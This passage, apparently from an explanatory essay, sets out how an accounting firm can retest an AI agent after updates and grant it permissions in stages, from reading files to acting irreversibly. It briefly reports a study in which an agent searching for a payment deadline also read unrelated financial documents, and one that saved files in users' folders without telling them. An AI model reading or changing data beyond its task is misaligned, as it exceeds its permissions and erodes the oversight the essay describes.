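Test results apply to the agent as it was during the test. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow, and retesting whatever the change affects.

A new model affects everything the agent does, so the firm should repeat the whole test. In Epoch's tests, the leading Claude and GPT models both scored 65% in October, but a month later their successors were 17 points apart. If the two tests were comparable, the update to Claude greatly improved its work for Epoch, while the updates to GPT made no difference. An update could presumably also make an agent worse at a particular job.

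After a small change, such as adding a calendar plugin, the firm can rerun just the tasks that use the calendar. It should also retest the agent after moving its client records to a new database or merging with another practice, because the agent will then encounter unfamiliar columns and more clients with the same surname. The same applies when new employees join, since they may word their requests differently. An agent that remembers earlier jobs also changes gradually on its own, without any announcement.

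Sometimes a firm starts to rely more on an agent that hasn't changed. In an example from V and colleagues, an assumption in a software design does no harm while people are still discussing the design, but matters a great deal once another agent has written code based on it. Similarly, the accountants' agent might list missing papers for an employee to check. If a second agent begins sending reminders straight from that list, errors in it can do much more harm, so the firm needs more evidence that the list is accurate.

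Because providers don't announce every change, the firm should keep about 100 old cases with known answers and run them every month. If an update has raised the error rate to 5%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 100 will fail. If the rate has risen only to 1%, the chance is 63%, so the monthly run may miss a small increase in errors. If a case fails, someone should go back to approving what the agent does until a full retest is complete.

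### Five levels of permission

A firm can grant an agent permissions in stages and ask for more evidence at each stage, rather than accept or reject the agent as a whole.

| Permission | Example | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Find out who hasn't sent papers | The provider's security record, and a check of which files the agent can open |
| Draft | Write reminders for an employee | A few dozen drafts, to see whether they save time |
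| Act with approval | Send each reminder after an employee agrees | A preview that shows the recipient and full text, and a measured catch rate for the employee |
| Act reversibly | Mark papers as received | Enough clean trials for the cost of undoing a mistake, and proof that undoing works |
| Act irreversibly | Send reminders that nobody has read | Enough clean trials for the full cost of a mistake, on the current version, and limits that hold against hostile mail |

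The order isn't strict. Letting an agent rename files unsupervised may be safer than letting it send emails that a tired employee has approved.

The accountants can let the agent read client files almost at once, because their provider has stored files well for ten years and that record is relevant here. They should block the agent's access to the payroll folder first, and check the log of what it opens. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, several students noticed that an agent searching for a payment deadline had also read unrelated financial documents.

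Drafting comes next and produces most of the evidence for later stages. An employee reads every draft anyway, so each one also tests the agent on the firm's own clients, provided somebody records the errors. The firm can also ask the agent to mark any draft it is unsure about. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. If nearly all the bad drafts are marked, the employee will know which drafts to check most closely.

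If an employee approves each message before the agent sends it, the preview has to show what will actually happen. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, the most common request, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. The firm can plant a few wrong reminders, as described earlier, to measure how many its employee catches.

An employee can correct a paper wrongly marked as received only if somebody notices the error. If a correct entry saves £1 and a wrong one costs £20 to find and fix, the threshold is about 4.8%, and 63 clean trials are enough. But if the agent marks missing papers as received in November and nobody finds out until after the filing deadline, correcting the record won't remove the client's penalty. The firm should therefore check the entries against the actual files every week, and practise restoring a few records before it relies on doing so. It also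 helps if the agent lists every change it makes, since eight of the students were surprised to find it had saved a schedule in their folder.

Suppose the firm sends 150 reminders a month and a wrong one costs £500. It would need five months to collect 750 clean trials, even if every reminder were independent. Epoch was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in October and 5.2 in November, so the agent's model could easily change before the firm finished. The firm could test faster by replaying last year's reminders, since it now knows who should have received one. It would have to hide everything that arrived after each reminder, or the agent could look up the answer.

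Without that, they should keep approving reminders. At 25p each, the approvals cost them £37.50 a month, out of the £300 the agent saves.

Emails with tax papers attached are different, because one sent to the wrong client could cost £50,000. No test the firm can run would justify letting the agent send them without someone reading them first. The firm could instead reduce the cost of a mistake by having the agent send a link that opens only after the client logs in. If a misdirected link costs £500 at most, the firm is back to needing 750 trials.

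### If a customer cannot test

A sole practitioner with 50 clients can't run 750 trials, and may not have a spare day to check them.

Small firms could pool their evidence. If 15 firms each recorded 50 clean reminders, they would have 750 in total, and a professional body could collect the results. The firms would need to use the same version of the agent with similar settings, and agree on what counts as an error. They would also have to report their failures, because results from satisfied customers alone would prove very little. Even then, the pooled figure wouldn't apply to a practice whose client list was much messier than the others, and that practice's own 50 trials would support only the claim that its error rate is below about 6%.

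Even without knowing how good the agent is, a customer can also choose settings that limit the damage. Holding outgoing mail for an hour lets someone cancel a mistaken email, if they check the queue. A cap of ten reminders a day limits how many clients one misunderstanding can reach before someone complains. The customer can block attachments and deletions too. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people faced with too many permission settings may just allow or forbid everything, so providers should make the cautious settings the default, which a small firm will probably keep.

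The practitioner can also decline to let the agent send reminders without her approval. With 50 clients and one reminder each a month, that permission would save her £12.50 a month in reading time. She can forgo the saving without feeling that she has fallen behind, and still let the agent write the drafts.
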